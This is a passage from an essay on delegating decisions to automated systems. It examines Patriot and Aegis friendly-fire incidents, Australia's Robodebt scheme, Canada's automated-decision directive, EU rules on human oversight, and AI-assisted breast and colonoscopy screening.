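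In Hawley's account, the second loss began when electromagnetic interference caused the radar to report a ballistic missile that did not exist. The tactical director, the officer in charge at the battalion's command post, ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready so that they would be prepared to fire. But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready. The director either did not know this would happen or forgot under pressure.

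The interceptor switched on its own seeker as it approached the missile's expected position. It detected a US Navy F/A-18 instead and destroyed it. The pilot, Nathan White, was returning to the carrier Kitty Hawk and died instantly (The Register, 2004).

An Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director because he had not aborted the interceptor in flight. Hawley thought this was hindsight bias, and that the crews had done what the Army had trained them to do. The standby arrangement was at least as much to blame, since it added a human check without a control that clearly meant "fire". Hawley's *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011) describes the Army's later remedy, a setting called Weapon Safe that requires operators to explicitly consent to each engagement. This restores human approval without relying on anyone to remember what a change of launcher status will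 do.

### The withdrawal of Patriot's authority to fire

US Patriot units carried out 11 engagements in the main combat phase of the war. Nine destroyed ballistic missiles, and the other two destroyed friendly aircraft and killed three aircrew. The Army considered this 18% error rate unacceptable. The figure is a share of engagements, so it does not measure the risk to a friendly aircraft flying within Patriot's range, and 11 engagements are too few to estimate an error rate reliably. The nine successes count in favour of delegation, since people could hardly have controlled those interceptions by hand.

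Patriot units operate under Air Force control. After the second loss, the Air Force barred them from firing without its specific authorisation, even in self-defence. This would have stopped a crew from firing on its own judgement, as the crew that shot down the Tornado had done. But ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for a crew to ask permission, so in Hawley's view the order effectively removed Patriot from the war. Iraq happened to fire no more ballistic missiles, so nobody found out what harm the restriction might have done. Hawley wrote in 2017 that the Air Force still held the authority for every Patriot shot.

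### Rote drills and the training that Hawley and his colleagues proposed

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre at Fort Bliss, asked Hawley's laboratory how to keep crews vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". A team spent the summer and autumn reading the inquiry documents, interviewing people and watching crews train. It recommended redesigning the work so that soldiers really made the firing decisions, and raising the level of expertise the Army expected of them.

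*Developing Effective Adaptive Missile Crews and Command and Control Teams* (Hawley and Mares, 2007) explains what was wrong with the training. The Army's board of inquiry had already criticised it for "rote drills" and concluded that Patriot was too lethal for crews trained to such a limited standard. Instructors taught air battles much as they taught soldiers to set up the equipment, by repeating routines until crews had mastered them. A crew could earn its entry-level certificate, which people in the units often compared to a learner's permit, on problems where everything was what it appeared to be.

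These drills built routine expertise, but Hawley and Mares argue that crews lacked adaptive expertise. They rely on the psychologist Gary Klein's account of quick decisions, in which an expert recognises a pattern, recalls a response that suited it before and imagines how it would work now. A crew drilled only on genuine missiles has no pattern for a friendly jet with a dead transponder, so it is likely to match the jet to a missile, the closest pattern it knows.

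The proposed training starts with the basics in straightforward scenarios, until each crew reaches a set standard. Crews who will work together then practise on confusing scenarios with surprises and get immediate feedback from an expert. Instructors should go beyond replaying the errors of 2003, because the next anomaly will probably be different. They should also retire a scenario after about three uses with the same group, since trainees start to recognise it and game it. Operators need to learn that the computer is usually right but sometimes wrong, without becoming so suspicious that they stop using it.

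Hawley and Mares cite a rule of thumb that a novice needs at least 5,000 hours of practice, or about two years of full-time work, to become an entry-level expert in a complex job. They also compare one US Patriot battalion's training programme with the preparation for similar jobs.

| Job | Time allowed or needed for full certification |
|---|---|
| US Patriot crew member in the battalion | 270 days after joining the unit |
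| Israeli Patriot tactical control officer | At least 31 months |
| US air traffic controller handling aircraft en route | 28 to 40 months |

The comparison is a little unfair, because the American figure leaves out initial schooling. Graves, Blankenbeckler and Stallings (2017), in *Enhancing Fire Control Decision-Making with the Patriot Cognitive Skills Trainer*, later put the initial course for enlisted Patriot operators at 20 weeks, which would raise the total to about 13 months, still less than half the Israeli minimum. Neither Hawley and Mares nor the inquiries they quote directly measured whether crews with longer training misidentify fewer aircraft.

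### Whether better training would be enough

From autumn 2005 to summer 2006, the laboratory's team watched a Patriot unit train for a test of new software, which engineers had written partly to correct the faults of 2003. The unit completed its training events, but individuals and crews missed their performance objectives. Friendly-fire errors like those in the war were still frequent during the test, which suggests that new software alone did not solve the problem. The unit had trained largely in the old way, so the results are not evidence against the proposed training.

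Hawley and his colleagues later tried their approach on soldiers from an operational unit, using expert instructors and repeated practice with feedback. The Armed Forces Journal article describes the results as positive but gives no figures. Units could then get the additional training equipment, but the Army did little to change how instructors taught. Its personnel system also kept moving soldiers to new jobs before they became proficient.

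Some crews did start to face surprises in training. Graves and colleagues watched exercises that certified units for missions overseas, in which simulator operators introduced unfamiliar situations at short notice. But in the crews they observed, a lieutenant always made the firing decisions, and officers had the shortest of the three basic courses, only a fraction of which covered Patriot. One private routinely worked as the officer's assistant, a job that normally goes to a sergeant. The researchers also built a computer-based course in decision-making. Soldiers rated themselves significantly better in six of 11 areas after taking it, but self-ratings are weak evidence that they would make better firing decisions.

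By 2017 Hawley doubted that any training could make supervision reliable. He called reliable supervisory control of a complex automated system "an unreasonable performance expectation" because people monitor poorly. Bainbridge had similarly called monitoring an impossible task. Hawley was no longer sure what "adequately trained" meant for such a job.

Yet the same essay argues that using Patriot safely requires a high level of expertise, which crews develop through hands-on practice with difficult cases. It also supports near-autonomous operation against large missile attacks, which could overwhelm human operators. These views are consistent if training reduces mistakes, but not enough to make supervision reliable.

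The two losses suggest that training helps with some failures much more than others. The crew gave the Tornado their full attention, so more vigilance would not have helped. Training could have taught them that a descending friendly jet can look like an anti-radiation missile, but they also needed better contact with headquarters. In the other loss, the tactical director needed to remember, during what looked like an attack, that an ordinary order had an unusual consequence. Weapon Safe deals with that problem better than training would. Neither training nor Weapon Safe helps much when a real missile leaves ten seconds to decide, and the Army then has to accept the machine's error rate or give up some of the protection.

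### Aegis crews from the Vincennes to the Gettysburg

The US Navy had faced a similar problem. In 1988 the cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. The ship carried Aegis, an automated system that tracks targets and controls a warship's weapons. According to Hawley and Mares, the Navy then spent more than ten years on research and concluded that good decisions depend mainly on situation awareness, meaning a grasp of what is happening and what will happen next, which only operators with deep expertise can develop. It also concluded that Aegis training must teach people to adapt when a situation does not fit the drill, and that ships must train whole teams as well as individuals.

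Events in the Red Sea tested how well the Navy had kept this up. On 22 December 2024, the Aegis cruiser Gettysburg fired at two US F/A-18s coming in to land on the carrier Harry S. Truman. Nobody died, but the first missile destroyed one jet after its crew had ejected, and the second passed one or two plane lengths behind the other.

Several of the causes resemble those of 2003. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* quotes investigators describing repeated faults in the ship's IFF equipment. The sailors on watch did not know it was failing. The data link that ships and aircraft use to share their positions had also dropped out repeatedly. The ship had reduced its radar coverage while a helicopter landed, and Houthi forces in Yemen had answered a US strike with drones and missiles sooner than the crew expected. The crew mistook the first jet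 for an anti-ship cruise missile.

Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) adds that observers on the Gettysburg believed all friendly aircraft had already landed. Someone then called over a voice circuit, "Stop shooting at us", but the battle watch captain did not order a ceasefire for almost five minutes.

The investigators treated the shot as the commanding officer's decision and judged it wrong given all the information available to him, so human approval did not prevent the error. They also found that he had low situational awareness and that his team could not help him regain it. This is almost exactly the failure that researchers had told the Navy to train against after the Vincennes incident.

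U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) attributes the incident to a lack of joint training between the cruiser Gettysburg and the strike group, and to poor cohesion and too little forceful backup on the ship. The Gettysburg had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the group, and had rejoined it in the Red Sea three or four days before the incident. One strike group official told investigators that they never had the chance to find out what did not work and try something else.

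So the Navy had known for years what kind of training it needed, and these crews had not done enough of it together. This supports the case for team training, but the equipment was also faulty, so training alone might not have been enough. The Navy has worked on both problems. The War Zone reports 15 training initiatives and more than $55 million spent on correcting deficiencies in Aegis, including an IFF problem that also affected other ships. One shoot-down does not prove that Aegis training fails in general, since more than 30 US warships had taken part in the wider campaign and Houthi forces had tried to attack the Navy more than 200 times.

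CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) states that Kuwaiti air defences mistakenly shot down three US fighters during combat with Iran in March 2026, and that all six aircrew ejected. But Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* cites people familiar with the matter who said that at least one Kuwaiti fighter was probably responsible. If fighters rather than a missile battery shot the aircraft down, we can learn little about automated missile defence from the incident.

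### Directive 3000.09 and human judgment

The US military's general rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Defense Department issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It requires the weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander might exercise that judgment by deciding to switch on an automatic mode in a particular place, against a particular threat. The directive does not require a person to approve each shot. It also calls for realistic testing, controls that trained operators can readily understand, and suitable training and procedures.

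The directive normally requires senior officials to approve new autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. It exempts some systems that people supervise, including those that defend staffed bases against very fast or very large attacks. Patriot's automatic mode seems to fit the exemption when it protects a base from ballistic missiles. The exemption matches Hawley's view of where high automation is justified, but it also covers the situations in which a supervisor has the least time to correct a mistake.

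An earlier requirement called for "positive human control" of systems such as Patriot. In *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems*, Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2006) took this to mean that people decide whether to fire by consciously working through the problem, rather than going along with the machine. Hawley complained in 2017 that, in practice, nobody had clearly defined the requirement, and officials treated it as met if there was "a warm body at the system's control station". The directive is more specific about testing and training, but it sets no minimum length of training or time in the job, so the Army can still decide whether 270 days in a unit is enough.

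## Government decisions about individuals: Robodebt and Canada's graded rule

A welfare office that suspects an overpayment can take weeks to check, while a Patriot crew may have less than a minute to overrule a computer. But the extra time does not help if, as in Australia's Robodebt scheme, nobody has the job of checking. From July 2015 to November 2019, the scheme compared tax and benefit records and billed people for supposed overpayments. According to Mortgage Business, an Australian trade publication, it raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people.

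Officials at the Department of Human Services, which ran the Centrelink benefit offices, proposed Robodebt, and the government adopted it in the 2015 budget to save money. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, investigated it. RealKM's *Robodebt royal commission findings revealed, individuals referred for criminal prosecution* quotes Holmes as saying that the work was rushed and that officials took little interest in whether the scheme was legal.

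### How income averaging produced false debts

The benefit a person may claim from Centrelink each fortnight depends on what they earned in that fortnight. The tax office usually had only their total income for a longer period, often the whole year. Robodebt's software spread this total evenly over the period and treated the average as the person's actual income in each fortnight.

Suppose, with simplified rates, that a worker earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the tax year, or A$26,000 in all, and then loses the job. For the other 13 fortnights the worker earns nothing and lawfully claims a benefit of A$500 a fortnight. The benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100 in a fortnight. Since the worker earned nothing while claiming, there is no debt.

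Averaging the A$26,000 over 26 fortnights gives A$1,000 a fortnight. That income would reduce the benefit by 0.5 × (A$1,000 − A$100) = A$450, to A$50 a fortnight. The software therefore calculates an overpayment of 13 × A$450 = A$5,850, although no overpayment occurred.

Casual workers who claim all year can have the same problem. If someone alternates between fortnights with A$2,000 of pay and fortnights with none, the correct benefit for the year is 13 × A$500 = A$6,500, because the benefit for a fortnight cannot fall below zero, however high the pay. Averaging gives only 26 × A$50 = A$1,300. Averaging can also miss real debts, for instance when someone does all their paid work while claiming and doesn't report it.

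The method is reliable only for people with steady earnings. An expert who reported to the Commission explained in The Conversation that it was therefore unreliable for many people without standard full-time hours. Students were especially likely to be affected because the academic and tax years do not coincide.

Cases that the routine could not handle were common in Robodebt, because people tend to claim benefits when something has interrupted their income. The software could not tell these people from steady earners, so it processed them all as routine cases. The argument about delegation usually depends on the assumption that such cases are rare.

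### The checks that officers used to make

Before Robodebt, when the two sets of records didn't match, a compliance officer looked at the file and could ask the employer for wage records before deciding whether the person owed anything. Under Robodebt, the person got a letter asking them to explain the mismatch, usually online. If they didn't reply, or couldn't produce payslips, the system used the average. In many cases no officer examined the file before the department demanded the money.

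Recipients therefore had to disprove the debt, sometimes with payslips from jobs they had left years earlier, even though the department had legal powers to get the same records from employers. They also had to work out that the software had assumed something false about their income. Officers had previously supplied this sort of adaptive expertise, which many recipients were poorly equipped to provide themselves. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended that the agency allow for people with unsettled lives, poor access to technology, little digital literacy or homes in remote areas.

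Keeping the officers would not have been enough if managers had told them to average incomes as the software did. APRA (2024), the Australian financial regulator, notes in its overview of the final report that the scheme broke the income rules in the Social Security Act and produced inaccurate results. A debt based on averaged income would have had the same legal flaw if an officer had approved it.

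### How the government handled warnings

Lawyers at the Department of Social Services had warned in late 2014 that averaging in this way was not consistent with the law. The proposal that went to ministers in 2015 nonetheless stated that no new legislation was needed.

Many recipients appealed to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviewed government decisions, and its first tier repeatedly ruled against income averaging. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* says that the scheme continued despite these rulings and several official inquiries. The first tier did not publish its decisions, so the department could accept a ruling against it in one person's case and keep averaging everyone else's income. The organisation also says the Commission heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after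 receiving debt notices.

Outside watchdogs did not stop the scheme either. Barnold Law's *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023) says the Commission's report makes damning comments about the offices of the Commonwealth Ombudsman and the Information Commissioner. The Goulburn Post reports that the Commission also criticised two of the responsible ministers, accusing Alan Tudge of using the media to discourage criticism and finding that Christian Porter should at least have told his department to show him its legal advice. The government stopped averaging only in November 2019, when it conceded in a Federal Court case that a debt calculated this way was unlawful.

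The government had plenty of expertise. Lawyers, tribunal members and some frontline staff recognised the problem, but none of them had the authority to stop the scheme, and the people who did have it did not act on what they were told. This failure differs from the deskilling that Bainbridge worried about, and more training for officers would have done little to prevent it.

### Compensation and reforms in Australia

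In 2020 the government settled a class action and decided to cancel every debt it had based wholly or partly on averaging. The prime minister, Scott Morrison, who had been social services minister when the scheme began, apologised that June. The claimants later went back to court with evidence the Commission had uncovered, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million.

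The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme made 57 recommendations. On automation, it asked the government to consider a consistent legal framework for automated decisions, with a clear way to seek a review, plain explanations on departments' websites, and published rules and algorithms that independent experts could examine. It also suggested giving a public body the power to audit automated decisions for fairness and technical quality.

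Other recommendations concern how warnings reach people who can act on them. Departments should attach any legal advice about the need for legislation to the proposals they send to ministers, and the tribunal's successor should publish important first-instance decisions. The Social Services department should finalise draft legal advice within three months or record why it has not. Parliament replaced the tribunal in 2024 and revived the Administrative Review Council, an expert body that the Commission wanted back. Progress on the wider legal framework has been slower. The Attorney-General's Department began consulting on it in November 2024.

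### Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making

Since April 2019, Canada's federal government has had a written rule for deciding what to delegate to machines. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* covers any technology that assists or replaces an official's judgement in an administrative decision about a client. This includes simple rule-based software like Robodebt's, as well as machine learning. *Law at the Speed of AI* suggests that the directive may extend to AI agents.

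Before building a system, a department completes a questionnaire that assigns the system to one of four impact levels. Decisions at Level I have little or no impact, and their effects are usually brief and reversible. Effects at Level II are moderate and short-term, those at Level III are serious and hard to reverse, and those at Level IV are very serious and often permanent. The level determines what the department must do. The main requirements in the directive's 2023 version were as follows.

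| Requirement | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert review | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts |
| Explanation | General explanation of common results | Individual explanation of any refusal | Individual explanation of any refusal | Individual explanation of any refusal |
| Human involvement | Software may decide alone | Software may decide alone | A person makes the final decision | A person makes the final decision |
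| Staff training | None | Documentation | Documentation and courses | Documentation and recurring courses, with proof of completion |
| Approval to operate | None | None | Deputy head of the department | Treasury Board |

At the two upper impact levels, Canada's rule forbids any arrangement on Sheridan and Verplank's scale in which the machine acts unless a person vetoes it. The department must also publish the completed questionnaire, consult its lawyers from the concept stage, test the data for bias and tell clients how to challenge a decision.

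The Treasury Board amended the directive on 24 June 2025. The Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government* describes the aims as more transparency, better testing and monitoring, and more accountability for senior officials. The four levels remain, and expert review and human involvement still increase with the level. The government's 2024 draft, *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, proposed that departments record complaints and every time a person overrode the system, then use these records to find faults. Such records would have been useful in Australia, where each successful appeal was evidence of an error that affected many other people.

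### A benefit decision under the directive

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's current questionnaire, the *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, has 65 questions about risk, together worth up to 169 points. Suppose a department wants software that uses annual tax records to decide whether people must repay unemployment benefits. The department might score the system like this, with invented scores in the last column.

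| Risk area | Maximum | Repayment system |
|---|---|---|
| Project | 22 | 12 |
| System | 17 | 9 |
| Algorithm | 15 | 5 |
| Decision | 8 | 8 |
| Impact | 52 | 34 |
| Data | 55 | 27 |
| Total | 169 | 95 |

The total is 56% of the maximum, which puts the repayment system in Level III (51% to 75%). An outside expert must review the system, and the department must publish the review or a summary. A competent reviewer would presumably ask how the software turns an annual income into fortnightly amounts. The deputy head must then approve the system, and an officer must make the final decision on each debt. The worker with the false debt of A$5,850 would receive an explanation and could see from it that the calculation had assumed steady earnings.

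A further 41 questions, worth up to 77 points, cover how the department manages the risks, for example through audit trails, privacy safeguards and an appeals process. If the department scores at least 80% on these, the tool deducts 15% from the risk score. The repayment system's 95 points would fall to about 81, or 48% of the maximum, which is Level II. The expert review and the individual explanation would still apply, but the software could issue debts without an officer. The deduction is reasonable if the safeguards work, but it depends on the department's own report of them and can remove the requirement for a person to decide.

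The scoring has other weaknesses. A system with the maximum score for both its impact and its type of decision would get 60 points from those areas, or 36%, and would stay in Level II unless it scored at least 27 points elsewhere. Most systems that make serious decisions about people would probably score that many, because they use personal data. Under the instructions, departments also choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know an answer. On the questions about risk, officials who had not checked whether averaging suited their clients could therefore end up with a lower score than officials who had checked and found a problem.

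Canada also uses software for more limited tasks in its benefit system. An impact assessment by the Government of Canada describes a machine-learning model that ranks Employment Insurance cases so officers can focus on those that matter most to claimants or to the programme. Officers keep their role, but the model influences which cases get their attention. The department adds random manual spot checks. If these include low-ranked cases, they can reveal some that the model should have sent to an officer.

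### How well departments comply

The evidence on compliance is patchy. When the directive was new, Research Money's *New algorithmic assessment tool promotes responsible use of AI in government* cited a newspaper report that departments had submitted only one assessment, which came from the Treasury Board itself. Departments have since published more, and World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground* found that nearly half of the published assessments concerned systems at the immigration department. That department may automate more decisions than others do, or other departments may be publishing fewer assessments than they should.

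The World Privacy Forum also heard that IT staff, who may know little about law or social impacts, ran many of the early assessments, and that the assessments improved when departments involved lawyers and specialists in the relevant service. Completing the questionnaire therefore takes expertise too, because someone has to know enough about claimants' lives to answer the impact questions properly.

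*Bureaucratic Silences* (2026) describes the assessment as mainly a check before deployment. A separate federal register lists the AI systems that departments are developing or using. Comparing the register with the list of assessments would be a good test of compliance, as long as the comparison left out systems that make no decisions about clients. It may be too early to judge the amended rules, because *SCITUS* (2026) gives 24 June 2026 as the deadline for existing systems.

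### Green's objection to human oversight

At Levels III and IV, the directive relies on an official to catch the software's mistakes. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), the policy scholar Ben Green surveyed 41 policies that prescribe such oversight and found that people are unable to provide it, partly because of automation bias. As a result, he argues, the policies provide a false sense of security and legitimise faulty algorithms without fixing them. When something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can also blame the official who approved the decision.

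Green would make institutions responsible instead, in two stages. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all, and provide evidence that any human oversight it proposes works. The public would then review this justification through a democratic process, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only if it won approval.

For the repayment system, the department could produce this evidence fairly easily. It could give officers 200 files, 50 of which contain a debt it knows is false, and count how many of the 50 they reject. If they approved 40 of the false debts, nobody could claim that the officer's final decision protects claimants. The 2023 version of the directive requires training for these officers but no such test.

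*Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a report by the EU's data protection supervisor (EDPS), similarly warns that adding a human reviewer does not by itself ensure oversight. The EDPS lists several mistaken assumptions, including that automation does not affect people's judgement and that operators have the authority to decide. Simmons & Simmons' *EDPS Publishes Report on Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) cites the report's example of advisers who could override a system but lacked the time, training and guidance to do so.

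### Replies to Green and what overseers need

Robodebt can be used against Green's proposal, because institutions failed there as well. Legal advisers, a tribunal and an ombudsman all had a chance to stop the scheme, but it lasted more than four years. Green could answer that most of them became involved after the launch, whereas his review would come before it. Public review in 2015 might well have exposed the legal problem, but only if the department had disclosed its lawyers' advice. An agency that hides such advice from ministers could presumably hide it from the public too.

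People may also fail at oversight because organisations design the job badly. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) lists four things an overseer needs, taken from earlier work by Sterz and colleagues: the power to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise a problem, control over their own conduct (they must not be exhausted, for example) and the motivation to do the job well. Robodebt's frontline staff could recognise the problem but had no power to stop the averaging, while Porter had the power but had not obtained the legal knowledge.

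Faas and colleagues also asked small groups of experts to oversee an AI system that graded student tests. Each participant had 20 minutes for two exercises with 41 answers each, or about 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this frustrating and ineffective. They preferred to look for the kinds of answers the AI tended to grade wrongly, or to concentrate on borderline cases. These were short workshops about what participants wanted from an interface, so they are weak evidence of how many errors each approach would catch. But they suggest that requiring someone to review every decision may produce worse work than directing reviewers to the doubtful cases.

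Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, accept that effective oversight may be impossible in some settings, and that poor oversight gives people responsibility without the ability to prevent harm. They would judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe. They also divide it into layers. One person might correct individual outputs as they appear, another might look for patterns across many cases and have the system redesigned, and a third might enforce the law. In Robodebt, an officer in the first layer could have cancelled one worker's false debt, but only someone in the second or third could have ended the income averaging.

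This brings them fairly close to Green, who also wants evidence that oversight works and attention to the system as a whole. They still disagree about whether to keep a person in each decision. Officers can obtain facts that the software lacks, such as payslips, and in the pooled experiments discussed earlier, combining people with AI produced gains where the people were better than the AI at the task. That is a good reason to keep officers for disputed or unusual debts, but a poor reason to have them approve every debt without new information. Green's criticism seems strongest against that kind of routine approval.

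### Article 22 of the GDPR and Article 14 of the AI Act

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. There are exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by a law with suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent. Where the exception is a contract or consent, the person can still demand human intervention, give their side and contest the result.

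The word "solely" in Article 22 gives organisations an incentive to add a token reviewer, since a decision with real human involvement falls outside the article. *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), from a Dutch regulator, quotes EU guidelines that bar organisations from avoiding the article "by fabricating human involvement". The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2023 that producing a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if lenders rely heavily on it. A benefits office that nearly always follows its software's recommendation could face a similar argument.

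Regulators have also become more specific about what counts as real human involvement. *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, from the Spanish data protection authority (AEPD), recommends assessing the reviewer's authority, competence, capacity, diligence and independence. Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* summarises July 2025 guidance that reviewers should consider all relevant factors, including any the algorithm did not use. By that standard, an officer who sees only the averaged income has not meaningfully intervened.

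Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires the makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it malfunctions, resist automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. A separate article requires organisations that use such a system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The AI Act thus requires both makers and these organisations to make useful human involvement possible, whereas the GDPR's test is whether a person was really involved in a decision. Neither law sets a minimum share of errors that overseers must catch.

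A checklist from the EDPS (2026) shows what this might mean in practice. It calls for oversight in proportion to the risk, with clear documentation, training and technical safeguards. According to the law firm DLA Piper, it also covers escalation procedures, logs, performance indicators, appeals and the investigation of root causes after a failure. Robodebt's managers would have struggled to answer the question about root causes because they treated each lost appeal as an isolated case.

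The AI Act's high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them. Shumaker's *EU AI Act* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for standalone uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices. The earlier date also applies to AI that public authorities use to grant, reduce or reclaim essential benefits. Even then, the Act would probably not apply to a scheme like Robodebt, because its definition of AI excludes software that only follows rules written by people. Article 22 of the GDPR and Canada's directive do not exclude such software.

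## Medical screening and diagnosis: gains from delegation and loss of skill

Cancer-screening programmes can learn more from their errors than Robodebt's managers did, because missed cancers usually show up later and can be counted. Medicine therefore has unusually good figures on what organisations gain by delegating decisions to machines, and some early figures on how delegation affects the skill of the people who remain.

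### The MASAI trial of AI in breast screening

European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read every screening mammogram (breast X-ray), but many countries are short of breast radiologists. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI), run from Lund University in Sweden, tested whether software could decide which mammograms need a second radiologist. Between April 2021 and December 2022, it randomly assigned 105,934 women at four screening sites to AI-supported reading or the usual reading by two radiologists. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes how the AI-supported reading worked.

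1. The software gives each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. Its makers calibrated it to put about a tenth of examinations in each group, though in the trial only 7.2% scored 10.
2. One radiologist reads an examination that scores from 1 to 9. Two radiologists read one that scores 10.
3. The radiologist can see the score from the start. For scores of 8 and above the software also marks suspicious spots, but the radiologist turns these marks on only at the end of the reading.
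4. The radiologist decides whether to recall the woman for more tests, or takes a difficult case to a meeting where two radiologists decide together. For the riskiest 1%, the instruction is to recall her unless the finding is obviously a false alarm.

The delegation is deliberately partial. The software can drop the second reading without a person's approval, which puts the decision at about level 7 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale. But a radiologist still looks at every mammogram and decides whether to call the woman back.

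| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| False alarms among those recalled | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers that appeared between screenings | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |

Radiologists using AI support did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers, with almost the same number of false alarms. The last row of the table comes from the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026), published after at least two years of follow-up, and from the counts in Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. Of all the cancers found by then in each group, screening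 had caught 80.5% (338 of 420) with AI support and 73.8% (262 of 355) without it.

The rate of cancers found between screenings was 12% lower with AI support, but the difference may be due to chance, since the data are consistent with anything from 35% lower to 18% higher. The researchers set out to show that the AI-supported rate was not more than 20% higher than the standard one, and they did. That is good news, but weaker than the university's announcement of "fewer missed cancer cases" suggests.

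AI-supported reading found 76 more cancers at screening, but only 11 fewer appeared afterwards. Chance may explain part of the difference of 65. Standard reading would probably have caught some of these extra cancers a round or two later, and finding those early helps. Others may never have harmed the woman, and treating those is harmful. Reassuringly, Hernström and colleagues found no increase in low-grade cancers confined to the milk ducts, a common candidate for unnecessary treatment. But Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?* that the trial measured neither overdiagnosis nor deaths from breast cancer.

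### Decisions that stayed with the radiologists

The radiologists often disagreed with the software. It gave 3,800 examinations its top score of 10, but the radiologists recalled only 1,110 women in the whole AI-supported group. Even among the 1% of women rated riskiest, they recalled fewer than four in ten. Recalling every woman with a score of 10 would have raised the recall rate from 2.1% to 7.2%, and most of the extra recalls would have been false alarms.

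MASAI can't show what would happen without radiologists, because at least one radiologist read every mammogram. Fourteen of the 16 radiologists had been reading screening mammograms for more than five years.

A Spanish study led by Esperanza Elías-Cabot went further and left low-risk mammograms unread by radiologists. Allegretto, in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*, reports that radiologists read only about a third of the examinations. According to the abstract on cancer.fr, their workload fell by 63.6% and detection rose from 6.3 to 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women. Recalls also rose by 14.8%, and the method failed the study's test on recalls. To learn how many cancers were in the unread mammograms, researchers need to count the cancers that appear later, because the higher detection rate does not give that number. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in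 Screening Mammography*, a systematic review from September 2026, concludes that the evidence supports using software as a second reader but not as a replacement for the radiologist. It adds that accuracy varied widely between studies, so a programme needs to test the software on its own patients.

Before each session in MASAI, a radiologist rolled a die to decide whether to read with AI or without it, so all the radiologists kept reading unaided about half the time during the trial. Many Swedish regions have started to adopt the AI-supported method. Their radiologists will presumably stop rolling the die and read with AI nearly all the time, and MASAI provides no evidence on how years of that would affect their skill.

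### The Polish colonoscopy study

The best-known evidence on gains from delegation and loss of skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor called an endoscopist examines the bowel with a camera, looking for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The standard measure of quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Software can now draw a box around possible growths on the screen during the procedure. In one randomised trial of 685 patients that Sánchez describes, the software raised the detection rate from 40.4% to 54.8%.

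Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) used records from four Polish centres to compare how often doctors found adenomas without AI before and after the centres introduced it into routine work. In the three months before, 19 experienced endoscopists found adenomas in 226 of 795 colonoscopies (28.4%). In the three months after, they found adenomas in 145 of the 648 colonoscopies they still did without AI (22.4%). The fall of six percentage points has a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation.

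The fall in detection does not prove that AI was the cause, because a before-and-after comparison by itself cannot separate the effect of AI from other changes between the two periods. For example, the patients may have differed. HMP Global Learning Network reports that patients aged 60 or over had 3.6 times the odds of an adenoma being found, so a somewhat younger group would lower the rate with no change in skill. The fall remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex, but they could adjust only for what the records contained. The season, staffing or workload may also have changed.

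The study had no comparison group of endoscopists at similar centres without AI. If such a group's detection rate had also fallen over the same months, from 28% to 24%, four of the six points would probably have nothing to do with AI. If it had stayed at 28%, the case against AI would be much stronger. The study concluded only that continuous exposure to AI "might reduce" detection.

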